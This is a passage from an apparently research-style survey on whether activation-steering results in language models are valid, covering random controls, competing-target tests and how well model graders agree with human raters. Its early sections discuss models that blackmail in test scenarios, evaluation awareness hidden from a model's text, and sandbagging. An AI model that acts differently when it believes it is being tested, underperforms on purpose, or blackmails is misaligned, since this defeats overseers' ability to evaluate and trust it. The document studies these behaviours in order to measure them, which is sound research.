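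The result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's control, because that control used random features and the bookshelf vector came from a pair of sentences. A difference between two sentences at a single token can contain many features, including some that happen to matter to the scenario. Anthropic's four prompt-pair vectors also came from single pairs, so the bookshelf vector is arguably a closer comparison for them than random features are. Random controls again had substantially smaller effects than the strongest vectors for Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

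Smith gives no blackmail rates, and the result comes from one model and one scenario. The team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under test. But if GLM-5 blackmails more often after steering towards deployment, a researcher can't attribute the increase to a changed belief, because an unrelated steering vector can cause as large an increase. The team also tried vectors meant to change what the model thinks a test is for, and early results suggested they were at least as effective as vectors meant to hide the test.

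### Measuring awareness that never reaches the text

If a model's mentions of being tested are unreliable, researchers need to detect the belief from its activations, and they need cases with known answers to check their methods. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model for this purpose. The model learned from synthetic documents to print the section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of tests and of the sign from its reasoning. A grader without information about what § means can't use it to identify the model's belief.

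The researchers checked the sign by telling the model in the system prompt that it was being evaluated.

| Prompts | Answers with the sign | Answers with the sign when told of an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agentic misalignment scenarios | 0.2% | 0.4% |

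The jump on HarmBench shows that the model prints the sign in response to the idea of an evaluation, not just to exam-style questions. The last row makes the results hard to apply to honeypots. The model hardly ever printed the sign in those scenarios, even when the prompt stated that it was being evaluated, although the original model mentioned being evaluated in 13.5 percent of its replies there.

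The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into likely words, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. None predicted the sign reliably. Montoya and colleagues' probes did better, with an AUC of 0.81 on the Nemotron model's responses and 0.71 on the Qwen model's, even where the mentions had been suppressed. But these probes had to separate test-like from deployment-like contexts, which may be easier than identifying the individual prompts that a model has recognised as tests.

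A probe that detects a test may not predict what the model does in response. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* fitted a direction that identified test framing with an AUC of about 0.81. As the title indicates, the direction did not identify sabotage, meaning deliberate underperformance.

Anthropic has used an activation oracle to estimate unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the estimated rate was very high for the unsteered model in the blackmail scenario, and suppressing the vector for being tested reduced it substantially. Because an oracle reads activations, it could still detect awareness in a model that had only stopped mentioning the test. But steering changes activations directly, so the oracle's estimate may change even if the model's belief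 hasn't.

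## Whether the effect belongs to the named property

In the GLM-5 experiment, a vector about a bookshelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector about being tested. A better grader would not have helped explain this, because the blackmail was real and only its cause was unclear. Any steering vector named after a property raises the same doubt about whether that property causes the effect, even if the grader measures the property perfectly.

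### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a psychological measure should agree with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and diverge from measures of different properties (discriminant validity). To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares the correlations. According to the summary in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when those share a method.

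A model grader's honesty scores may mostly reflect a general impression of the reply, even when their correlation with human ratings of honesty suggests convergent validity. For example, the scores might correlate at 0.6 with the human ratings but at 0.8 with the same grader's politeness scores.

A steering vector needs discriminant validity too, because it can change several properties at once. For example, a vector labeled "honesty" might actually make a model contradict its users. When users are mistaken, contradicting them makes the replies more honest, and a perfect honesty grader would record that gain. The problem would show up only in a test where the users are right.

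### Random-direction controls

The usual control is to steer with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector works as well as the chosen one, the effect probably comes from disturbing the activations and not from anything specific to the chosen vector.

In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) applied this control to three models that read chest X-rays. For each of 624 labelled X-rays, they asked each model whether the patient had pneumonia and compared its preference for "Yes" or "No" with the label, so they needed no model grader. They built one vector from statements about pneumonia and another from X-rays with and without it. They built a third, meant as a control, from affirmative and negative answers.

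With a fixed cut-off for a positive diagnosis, the pneumonia-text vector raised the F1 score of one model, MedGemma, from 0.576 to 0.868, and the yes/no vector raised it to 0.873. Steering apparently just made the model more likely to say yes. When Farina and colleagues used other images to choose a separate cut-off for each condition, the unsteered model scored 0.891 and the model with the pneumonia-text vector scored 0.885.

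Another control used 20 random vectors at the layer and strength of each chosen vector. In the CheXOne model, all three chosen vectors scored within or near the random range at the fixed cut-off. MedGemma's pneumonia-text vector scored above the random range but didn't improve diagnosis. In that case, the random control could rule out a general disturbance as the cause of the high score, but not a tendency to say yes.

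The third model, NV-Reason, provides better evidence of an effect specific to pneumonia. With separate cut-offs, its F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the text vector and 0.873 with the image vector, but only to 0.798 with the yes/no vector. However, calling every X-ray pneumonia would also score 0.769, and the unsteered model gave almost no probability to either "Yes" or "No". Farina and colleagues think steering probably both restored the answer format and improved the separation of sick from healthy patients.

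Random vectors are a weak control because, in a high-dimensional space, a random vector is usually almost at right angles to any fixed direction. In d dimensions, the cosine between the two averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for activations with 4,096 entries. A random vector therefore contains almost none of the target property or of related properties. If the chosen vector has a larger effect on the score than a random one, it contains something that matters to the score, which could be the target property, a related property or a tendency to answer yes.

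*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that a steering vector can have a larger effect than a random control even when other directions work better. The vectors were meant to make a model perform a particular language task. In a Qwen model, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of the same length, but three other, non-random directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, the effect was much more selective, with 0.824 for the target vector and between −0.316 and 0.085 for the four comparison directions.

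A single random vector is also an unreliable baseline, since it can change behaviour by itself. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the study's measure of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. The comparison can also fail if researchers fit the steering strength to each context. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely worked at a fixed strength, but did about as well as learned directions on several tasks when the strengths were fitted. Fitted strengths contain information about the task, so a random direction that uses them is not a task-independent control.

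### SteerCheck

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, August 2026) matched directions by their side effects instead of by length. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. *SteerCheck* adjusted each direction's strength until the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered models' predictions on neutral prompts, unrelated to the target behaviour, was between 0.09 and 0.11. Every direction then caused about the same amount of off-target change.

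They tested a vector against sycophancy in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and compared it with 320 directions from each of three families:

- isotropic directions, which are random in the whole activation space;
- PCA directions, which are random combinations of the eight directions along which activations vary most;
- sign-randomised directions, which repeat the construction of the tested vector but flip the sign of each contrastive pair's difference at random.

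The tested vector shifted the model's preference towards the truthful answer by 4.23, measured in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| Control family | Standard deviation of cosine with tested vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the tested vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| PCA | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
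| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Luo and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.01 in advance. The tested vector passed against the first two families (p = 0.009) but failed against the sign-randomised family (p = 0.016). However, all four directions that beat it were similar to it, with cosines above 0.80.

Flipping signs at random might seem to destroy the property, but an extreme case shows why it doesn't. Suppose every pair had exactly the same difference between its positive and negative activations. After random flips, some differences cancel, and what remains is a multiple of that difference. Rescaling turns it into either the original vector or its exact reverse. Real pairs differ from one another, so the overlap is only partial. Luo and colleagues predict its spread with

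A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the average difference, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A was 0.606 here, close to the 0.577 they measured. Adding more pairs doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, because the part along u and the total length shrink at the same rate.

The failed comparison is therefore only weak evidence against the vector. The way the effect changes with the cosine is more informative. The isotropic directions produced 26.5 percent of the tested vector's effect on average. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 produced 73 percent, and those with a cosine of about 0.69 produced 91 percent. The exact reverse of the vector had an effect of −3.90, so the effect wasn't just a general disturbance. But many directions quite different from the tested one would have produced most of its effect. Luo and colleagues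 worked out this pattern for one behaviour at one layer, after seeing the main results.

The full test also required the vector to do well on its least favourable questions, and the vector failed this part against all three families. To check that a vector could pass the full test at all, Luo and colleagues tried a positive control, a vector for continuing English text in French. It passed in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

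Another experiment comes closer to the imagined honesty vector. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. They scored two models in two ways each. In all four cases, steering against sycophancy improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the models oppose users in general. The results for free text were different. Human raters found that steered DeepSeek corrected mistaken users more often without doing noticeably worse with correct ones, while Qwen showed no reliable improvement. (The study's model grader failed its own calibration.)

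In November, Raj (2026) found a clearer advantage over controls in *How Far Can You Steer?*. Raj fixed 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength before the final test. On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while random, label-shuffled and KL-matched directions had average effects near zero. This is strong evidence that the effect is not due to a general disturbance. The comparison with shuffled labels is weaker evidence, because a shuffled direction is as likely to point away from the tested vector as towards it, so the average effect should be near zero even if individual shuffled directions have large effects.

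Raj's free-text results vary by behaviour. A model grader's sycophancy ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted. A vector that controlled hallucination should lower it in one of those cases, so a disturbance explains this result better. Raj also cautions that even when an effect is specific to one direction, that direction may not be the model's only representation of the behaviour.

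### The competing-target test

A vector for a similar property is a stricter control than a random direction. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, October 2026) proposed comparing a vector with one built in the same way for a competing target, using Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism as the two targets. A Kantian asks whether an act follows the right moral rule, while a utilitarian asks how much welfare it would bring about. Both might condemn lying to a friend, but for different reasons.

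The Kantian vector is the activations recorded under an instruction to decide as a Kantian would, minus those recorded under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. Unlike the neutral instruction, the Kantian one asks for an ethical framework and also specifies which one, so the vector might promote ethical reasoning of any kind.

Suppose the Kantian vector's effect on the Kantian score is g + f, where g comes from the request for a framework and f from the choice of Kant. A random vector contains neither the request nor the choice, so subtracting its effect leaves g + f. The utilitarian vector also contains the request, so subtracting its effect removes g if the request affects the score equally in both cases.

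Let Y_F(q) be a reply's score for framework F under a control q, which is either a vector or an instruction, with q = 0 for the unsteered reply. The change that q causes is

Δ_F(q) = Y_F(q) − Y_F(0)

For a target t and its competitor c, selectivity measures how much more one control moves the target's score than the competitor's:

Sel(q) = Δ_t(q) − Δ_c(q)

Specificity compares the two vectors on the target's score alone:

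Spec(t) = Y_t(v_t) − Y_t(v_c)

Xu and Sun report the average specificity over the two frameworks. This average equals the average selectivity of the two vectors towards their own targets, because the unsteered scores cancel. Averaging also removes most of the bias that would arise if one vector had a stronger general effect.

An example with invented scores shows how the measures differ from an ordinary gain.

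| Condition | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Compared with no steering, the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20 and the utilitarian vector raises the utilitarian score by 0.17, so both seem to work. But their selectivities are 0.05 and −0.01, and specificity is 0.02 for both frameworks (0.70 − 0.68 for the Kantian and 0.67 − 0.65 for the utilitarian). The utilitarian vector raises the Kantian score almost as much as the Kantian vector does.

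In the study, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model graded every reply for both frameworks. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: the standard the reply used, how the reply applied it to the situation, and whether it supported the conclusion. The framework's score was the total divided by six. Xu and Sun set the smallest useful difference at 1/12, or half a rubric point. They classed a vector pair as below this margin only if the upper 95 percent confidence bound was below it. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which could result from having too few situations.

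Xu and Sun used prompting as a positive control. If plainly asking for Kantian or utilitarian reasoning hadn't separated the scores, the problem could have been the grader or the situations. The table shows the results for three models, pooled over 32 moral situations that hadn't been used to build the vectors.

| Model | Separation by naming the framework in the prompt | Average specificity of the vectors | Upper bound (margin 0.083) |
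|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Prompting could have an advantage if the instruction shared wording with the rubric. But instructions that named a framework worked about as well as instructions that defined it. In separate checks, the grader gave text no credit for applying a framework if the text only named it.

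Three vector settings had earlier passed a more conventional test on four development situations. They raised their target's score by a useful amount, beat random vectors and preserved text quality, but their specificity was near zero even on those situations.

### Identical replies

One of Xu and Sun's checks needs no grader. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt and vector always produced the same reply. If the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produce identical replies, any consistent grader must score them the same, so specificity is zero for that pair. If the two replies are identical in a share π of pairs, the average absolute specificity can't exceed 1 − π.

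At the lower strength, 20 percent of the pairs on the first eight situations were identical word for word in Llama, 19 percent in OLMo and 59 percent in Qwen. At twice that strength, the figures were 5, 8 and 31 percent. The two instructions never produced identical replies.

Even with 59 percent identical pairs, the upper limit is 0.41, far above the margin of 0.083, so the conclusion still depends on grading the other pairs. Identical replies also have two possible causes. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of the identical replies differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most matched the unsteered reply, so neither vector had changed the text.

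### Frameworks and tones

The Qwen result could mean that the vectors were too weak to separate the frameworks. The main experiment used at most half of the natural strength, which is the average size of the activation change that the framework instruction itself produces. Xu and Sun therefore tried full and double natural strength. They also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, to see whether their method could separate any pair of targets at all.

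| Model | Frameworks, natural strength | Frameworks, double | Tones, natural strength | Tones, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| OLMo | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

At double strength, the tone vectors exceeded the margin in all three models, and each moved the text towards its own tone. The framework vectors exceeded the margin only in OLMo, where both lowered the utilitarian score but the Kantian one lowered it more. The text in OLMo also fell below the study's quality limits.

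The geometry of the vectors explains much of the contrast. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a specific part d:

s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the specific part has (1 − c)/2 of the squared length. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, which leaves 5 to 8 percent for the specific part. The two tone vectors had cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, which leaves 25 to 40 percent.

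The shared part of the framework vectors pointed in much the same direction as a vector for "apply an ethical framework" with no framework named. It was less similar to a vector for a filler paragraph as long as the framework definitions, so the extra text in the instructions can't explain most of the shared part. Steering with only the part specific to each framework, at four times its natural strength, separated the frameworks 19 to 43 percent as much as prompting did.

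### Limits of the competing-target test

The study covers three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models might separate ethical frameworks more clearly. Most of its experiments used eight situations, although the main finding held on 24 more. Almost all the experiments steered at a single layer. One other layer in Llama reached the margin, with a specificity of 0.09, but the layers around it did not.

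The scores also depend on model graders, and no human scored the replies. A second grader, Claude Opus 4.6, rescored part of the main experiment. Its scores led to the same classifications for that part, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first grader's at only 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model. This disagreement could hide a small difference between the vectors, but it is less likely to hide a large one because both graders easily separated the prompted replies.

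The test also requires targets that compete on the same output. Welfare and duty compete because a reply that bases its decision on one alone can't also base it on the other alone. A competitor for honesty is harder to name, since an honest reply can also be polite, cautious or blunt. Researchers could still compare an honesty vector with a bluntness vector, but a rise in both scores wouldn't be a failure if honest replies should be somewhat blunter.

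### Testing the relations among many values

Some theories predict how a whole set of properties should be related, so researchers can test many vectors at once. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a version with 20 values. For two values k steps apart, they took the predicted similarity to be

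cos(k × 18°)

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. They built a vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, and compared the cosines between the results with the predictions.

On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 base model, mean-difference vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the predictions, and a method using sparse-autoencoder features reached 0.51. Three methods that optimise a vector directly for the desired answers had correlations between 0.03 and 0.12, none distinguishable from zero. Yet these three raised the choice of the intended answer by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, not much less than the 9.4 to 11.7 points for the methods based on activation differences. Measuring only the target value would therefore have missed most of the difference between the two groups of methods.

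The comparison is harder to interpret on the Llama model. Three of the methods based on activation differences raised the intended answer by 17.6 to 19.9 points, while the optimised methods raised it by only 6.0 to 7.5, so the optimised methods may have failed to match the theory because they were less effective. However, a fourth activation-difference method, ODESteer, raised it by only 6.6 points and still had a correlation of 0.31, so effectiveness is not the whole explanation.

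One argument can express several values, so neighbouring values could also have similar vectors because they share training examples. When Abootorabi and colleagues gave priority to examples with a single value label, the correlations fell but the difference between the two groups of methods remained. It also remained after they paraphrased all the questions and answers.

They then steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. The methods whose vectors matched the circle better also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. This is more direct evidence than the cosines because it comes from the model's behaviour, though only from its multiple-choice answers.

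Vectors could pass this test but still fail the competing-target test. Subtracting the average of all 20 vectors removes what they have in common, such as a general tendency to express values. The remaining differences might match Schwartz's circle well even if steering with the original vectors mostly adds the common part. Xu and Sun's framework vectors had such a common part.

### Different vectors with the same effect

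Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one vector as the right one. For small changes, steering shifts the model's output scores by about

αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how each output score responds to each entry of the activation. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0, and

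J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ produce the same output. Suppose that activations have two entries and the output depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same effect, although their cosine is only about 0.2.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only if some direction v₀ has no effect on the output. Because J changes with the prompt, v₀ would have to leave the output unchanged for every prompt. A language model also has many more possible next tokens than activation entries, so the shape of J doesn't guarantee that such a direction exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath point to measurements in which activations varied along few directions. But those measurements came from 200 prompts, and with one activation per prompt they could span at most 200 of the Llama model's 4,096 dimensions, so nearly all of the space would have looked unused in any model. They acknowledge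 that they didn't check whether the unused directions are the ones that have no effect on the output.

They also added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Trait scores from trained classifiers differed little. The average standardised difference was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 conventionally considered small.

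The models' output scores did change, though. When the added direction was as long as the steering vector, the change in Qwen was 67 to 73 percent as large as the difference between steering with the original vector and with a random one. Geometry alone would give about 71 percent, because the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times the length of either. The added directions therefore affected Qwen's output about as much as any random direction would. For truthfulness, adding such a direction changed the output more than the steering itself had. The experiment shows that different vectors can get similar trait scores, but not that they produce indistinguishable behaviour.

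Even the weaker result means that a high trait score can't establish that a vector is the model's own representation of honesty, since other vectors may score just as high. SteerCheck supports this, finding that directions with a cosine of only 0.30 had 73 percent of the tested vector's effect. But a vector can be specific to honesty without being unique, because several vectors could make a model more honest without making it more contrary. Behavioural tests can check whether they do.

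Non-uniqueness also affects how we can interpret the value experiments. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the optimised vectors work through shortcuts, because their cosines don't match Schwartz's circle. But optimisation might instead have added components that change the cosines and have little effect on behaviour. The vectors' less predictable effects on other values are better evidence for shortcuts, because components that don't affect behaviour couldn't have caused them.

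## What agreement with human raters does and does not show

Most of the experiments described so far depend on a model grader, and many steering studies defend their grader by showing that it agrees with human raters. Feng and colleagues explicitly present such a comparison as an answer to the charge of circularity. How far agreement supports a measured steering effect depends on who the raters were, which replies they saw and whether they followed the same instructions as the grader.

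### Measures of agreement

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when the scores fall exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It does not measure whether one set is higher overall. If people rate three replies 1, 2 and 3 and a grader rates them 3, 4 and 5, r is 1, although the grader scores every reply two points too high.

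The formula for Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement on labels used earlier, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of replies on which the two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected from how often each rater uses each label. If 90 percent of replies are harmless, a grader that calls everything harmless is right 90 percent of the time, but its κ is zero.

Krippendorff's α extends the same idea to several raters and to numerical scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. A common version, ICC(3,1), first removes each rater's average leniency.

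Researchers also use these measures to compare people with one another, since a grader can hardly be expected to match people who disagree among themselves. In AxBench, according to Yang and colleagues, five people each rated 30 steered answers from six methods applied to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with those of the grader, GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues take this as support for using the same grader and scales in SteerScope.

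A grader can correlate with human raters about as well as they correlate with each other and still miss part of what they agree on. Suppose each person's rating is a judgment common to all the raters plus independent personal noise. If two raters correlate at 0.57, each correlates with the common judgment at √0.57, or about 0.75. A grader that reproduced the common judgment exactly would therefore correlate with each person at 0.75, not 0.58. If 0.58 is an average over individual raters, the grader's correlation with the common judgment is about 0.77. About 40 percent of the variation in its scores would then come from something else, which could be random error or a tendency to give higher scores for a surface marker.

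### Who rated which replies

| Study | Raters | Replies | Raters' instructions | Agreement with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Five people | 30 each, from six methods | Not described by Yang and colleagues | r = 0.58 |
| Feng and colleagues | Three experts with PhDs | 200, covering ten traits at four strengths | The grader's 1–5 rubric | Average r = 0.91 |
| Jafari and colleagues | One postgraduate student | 50, from two evaluation protocols | The grader's prompt | ICC about 0.70 |
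| *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* | One annotator | 102, about half of them corrupted text | The grader's protocol and label definitions | 94% accuracy |

In the last three studies, the raters worked from the same instructions as the grader. Comparing their ratings with the grader's shows whether the grader applies the instructions as a person would, but it can't reveal a fault in the instructions. For example, a person who followed AxBench's concept rubric would also give full marks to the string of nautical words described earlier.

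The ratings that people check may also differ from the ones behind a study's main results. Feng and colleagues' experts rated replies to scenarios adapted from a personality questionnaire, without seeing the steering strengths or one another's scores. They used a 1–5 scale, whereas the 0–100 trait scores came from different questions and a different rubric. GPT-4o graded the PersonalityBench results, and the experts did not check its grades.

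*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model as its grader. A human annotator checked 102 replies, chosen partly by the grader's labels (normal, concept-related or corrupted), and agreed with the grader on 96 of them, a κ of about 0.91. However, the grader had labelled 51 of these replies corrupted, and nonsense is easy to recognise. Among the other 51, the annotator agreed on 46, or 90 percent, with a wide 95 percent interval of about 79 to 96 percent because the sample is small. The study uses these labels to find the steering strength at which a concept first appears, so that estimate could be distorted if the grader's accuracy changes with strength. The reported agreement figures can't show whether it does, because they pool all the replies.

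Some graders agree poorly with human raters. The grader in Luo and colleagues' SteerCheck study had a macro-F1 of 0.562 against human labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the separate labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Luo and colleagues treated that score as a failed calibration, so their human ratings of free text are better evidence than the grader's.

### Large differences are easy to agree on

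Feng and colleagues calculated each trait's correlation from 20 replies, one to each of five questions at four steering strengths. Steering changed some traits so much that the raters could agree closely just by noticing the change. For the trait "careless", the grader's average scores in the main experiment were 0.7, 2.8, 83.8 and 96.2 as the strength rose from −1 to 2, which would be about 1.0, 1.1, 4.4 and 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

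Suppose the grader and the experts both gave these averages but agreed on nothing else, so that their ratings at each strength scattered independently around the average with a standard deviation of 0.6. The variance between strengths would be 3.15 and the variance within each strength 0.36, so the correlation would be

r = 3.15 / (3.15 + 0.36) ≈ 0.90

The correlation reported for "careless" could arise even if the grader were no better than chance at telling which of two replies at the same intervention strength was more careless.

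Steering strength probably doesn't explain the agreement on every trait. Steering changed dependability much less, because the unsteered model already scored 93.5. Differences between strengths alone could produce the reported correlation of 0.88 only if the ratings scattered by no more than about 0.16 points, so the raters probably agreed about individual replies as well. Separate correlations for each strength would show whether they did, but the study reports only pooled ones.

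Some validation studies make the task easier still by choosing pairs of replies that the grader scored very differently. If the grader scored one reply below 20 and another above 70, nearly all people asked which has more of the trait will agree with the grader. But steering effects can be far smaller than that gap. For example, Feng and colleagues' vector for self-interest raised the score from 7.7 to 12.6 at strength 1.

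A rough calculation shows how little we can learn from the easy pairs. If each of the grader's scores has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 15 points, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 21 points.

| True difference between two replies | Pairs that the grader puts in the right order |
|---|---|
| 60 points | 99.8% |
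| 5 points | 59% |

Suppose the grader also adds five points to any reply with a certain marker. If the reply with less of the trait has the marker, the grader still orders 99.5 percent of the 60-point pairs correctly, so a few hundred such pairs would be unlikely to reveal the bias. Yet a steering vector that added the marker to every reply and changed nothing else would raise scores by five points, about as much as the self-interest vector did.

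### When graders agree with one another

Comparing several model graders costs less than hiring people and reveals errors specific to one model. Jafari and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same steered answers. Across all methods, α was 0.81, which they describe as strong agreement. They also report α for each method on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

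| Method | α | ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| LoReFT (learned changes to activations) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LAT (main direction of contrastive differences) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| PCA (main direction of positive examples) | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) | 0.33 | 0.51 |

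The pooled figure is higher than the figures for six of the seven methods. Pooling methods has the same effect as pooling strengths, because graders who disagree about the answers from each method can still agree that one method works better than another. Jafari and colleagues suggest that DPO's answers express concepts more subtly, which makes them harder to score. The table doesn't list MetaSteer, the study's proposed method, but MetaSteer also trains with DPO.

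A difference in leniency between graders lowers α but not ICC(3,1). The gap between the two is large for prompting and DPO but close to zero for the difference of means, so the graders' leniency differs more for some methods than for others. The ranking of methods stayed the same whichever grader Jafari and colleagues used, which supports claims about which method is better, but claims about the size of an improvement are less well supported.

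One example shows how agreement about the order of two answers can hide disagreement about the size of the difference between them. The question was which drawers to have for clothes, and the target concept was scientific terms related to research findings. GPT-4o-mini and the human annotator each rated one answer from prompting and one from DPO.

| Answer | Rater | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
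|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Grader | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Prompting | Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| DPO | Grader | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| DPO | Human | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The grader and the person both preferred the DPO answer, but its advantage in harmonic mean was 1.0 points using the grader's ratings and 0.3 using the person's. Their ratings matched in four of the six cases and never differed by more than one point. This single pair of answers shows that small disagreements can add up to a large difference in the measured effect, but it can't show which way the grader errs in general.

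Graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose three graders each mislabel 10 percent of replies. If their errors are independent, any two agree on 82 percent of replies, and all three are wrong together on only 0.1 percent. Now suppose all three mislabel the same 8 percent because of a marker in those replies, and each independently mislabels another 2 percent. Each grader is as accurate as before, but any two now agree on 96 percent of replies, and all three are wrong together on at least 8 percent.

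Averaging over graders has the same weakness. In another part of the study, Jafari and colleagues used six graders on 150 concepts. The reliability of a single grader was only 0.396. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters, each with reliability ρ, gives

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = (6 × 0.396) / (1 + 5 × 0.396) ≈ 0.80

which matches the figure they report for the average. The formula counts everything the graders have in common as signal, including a taste for the same marker. These six came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, like the models the study steered, so a same-family advantage is possible as well. Agreement with blinded human raters is stronger evidence, and the three-grader panel in the cross-encoding study had that too.

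### When steering changes the grader's accuracy

In Schultzberg's example, condition-dependent error turned a real improvement into an apparent loss. Such error can also create an apparent effect where there is none, even if the grader agrees well with people overall. Suppose a researcher tries to steer a model towards carelessness, but the steering vector only gives it a breezy tone. The true share of careless replies stays at 20 percent, but the grader mistakes the tone for carelessness in many careful replies.

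Sensitivity is the share of careless replies that the grader labels careless, and specificity is the share of careful replies that it labels careful.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of careless replies | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Careless replies labelled careless | 18% of all replies | 19% |
| Careful replies labelled careless | 4% of all replies | 20% |
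| Observed rate | 22% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 79% |

The grader's scores show a gain of 17 percentage points where there is none. If the researcher checks the grader on a sample in which 80 percent of the replies are unsteered, its accuracy will be 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 79 = 91 percent, and κ will be about 0.74. Both figures look good mostly because the grader works well on unsteered replies, which make up most of the sample.

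A grader's errors can make an intervention's effect look larger or smaller than it is. The grader in Xu's study of analogies overrated unsteered answers more than steered ones, so it measured only about a third of the gain from steering that human raters did.

### Correcting the rates

If researchers know the grader's sensitivity and specificity in each condition, they can undo the error. For a true rate p, the grader's observed rate q combines correct detections and false alarms:

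q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives

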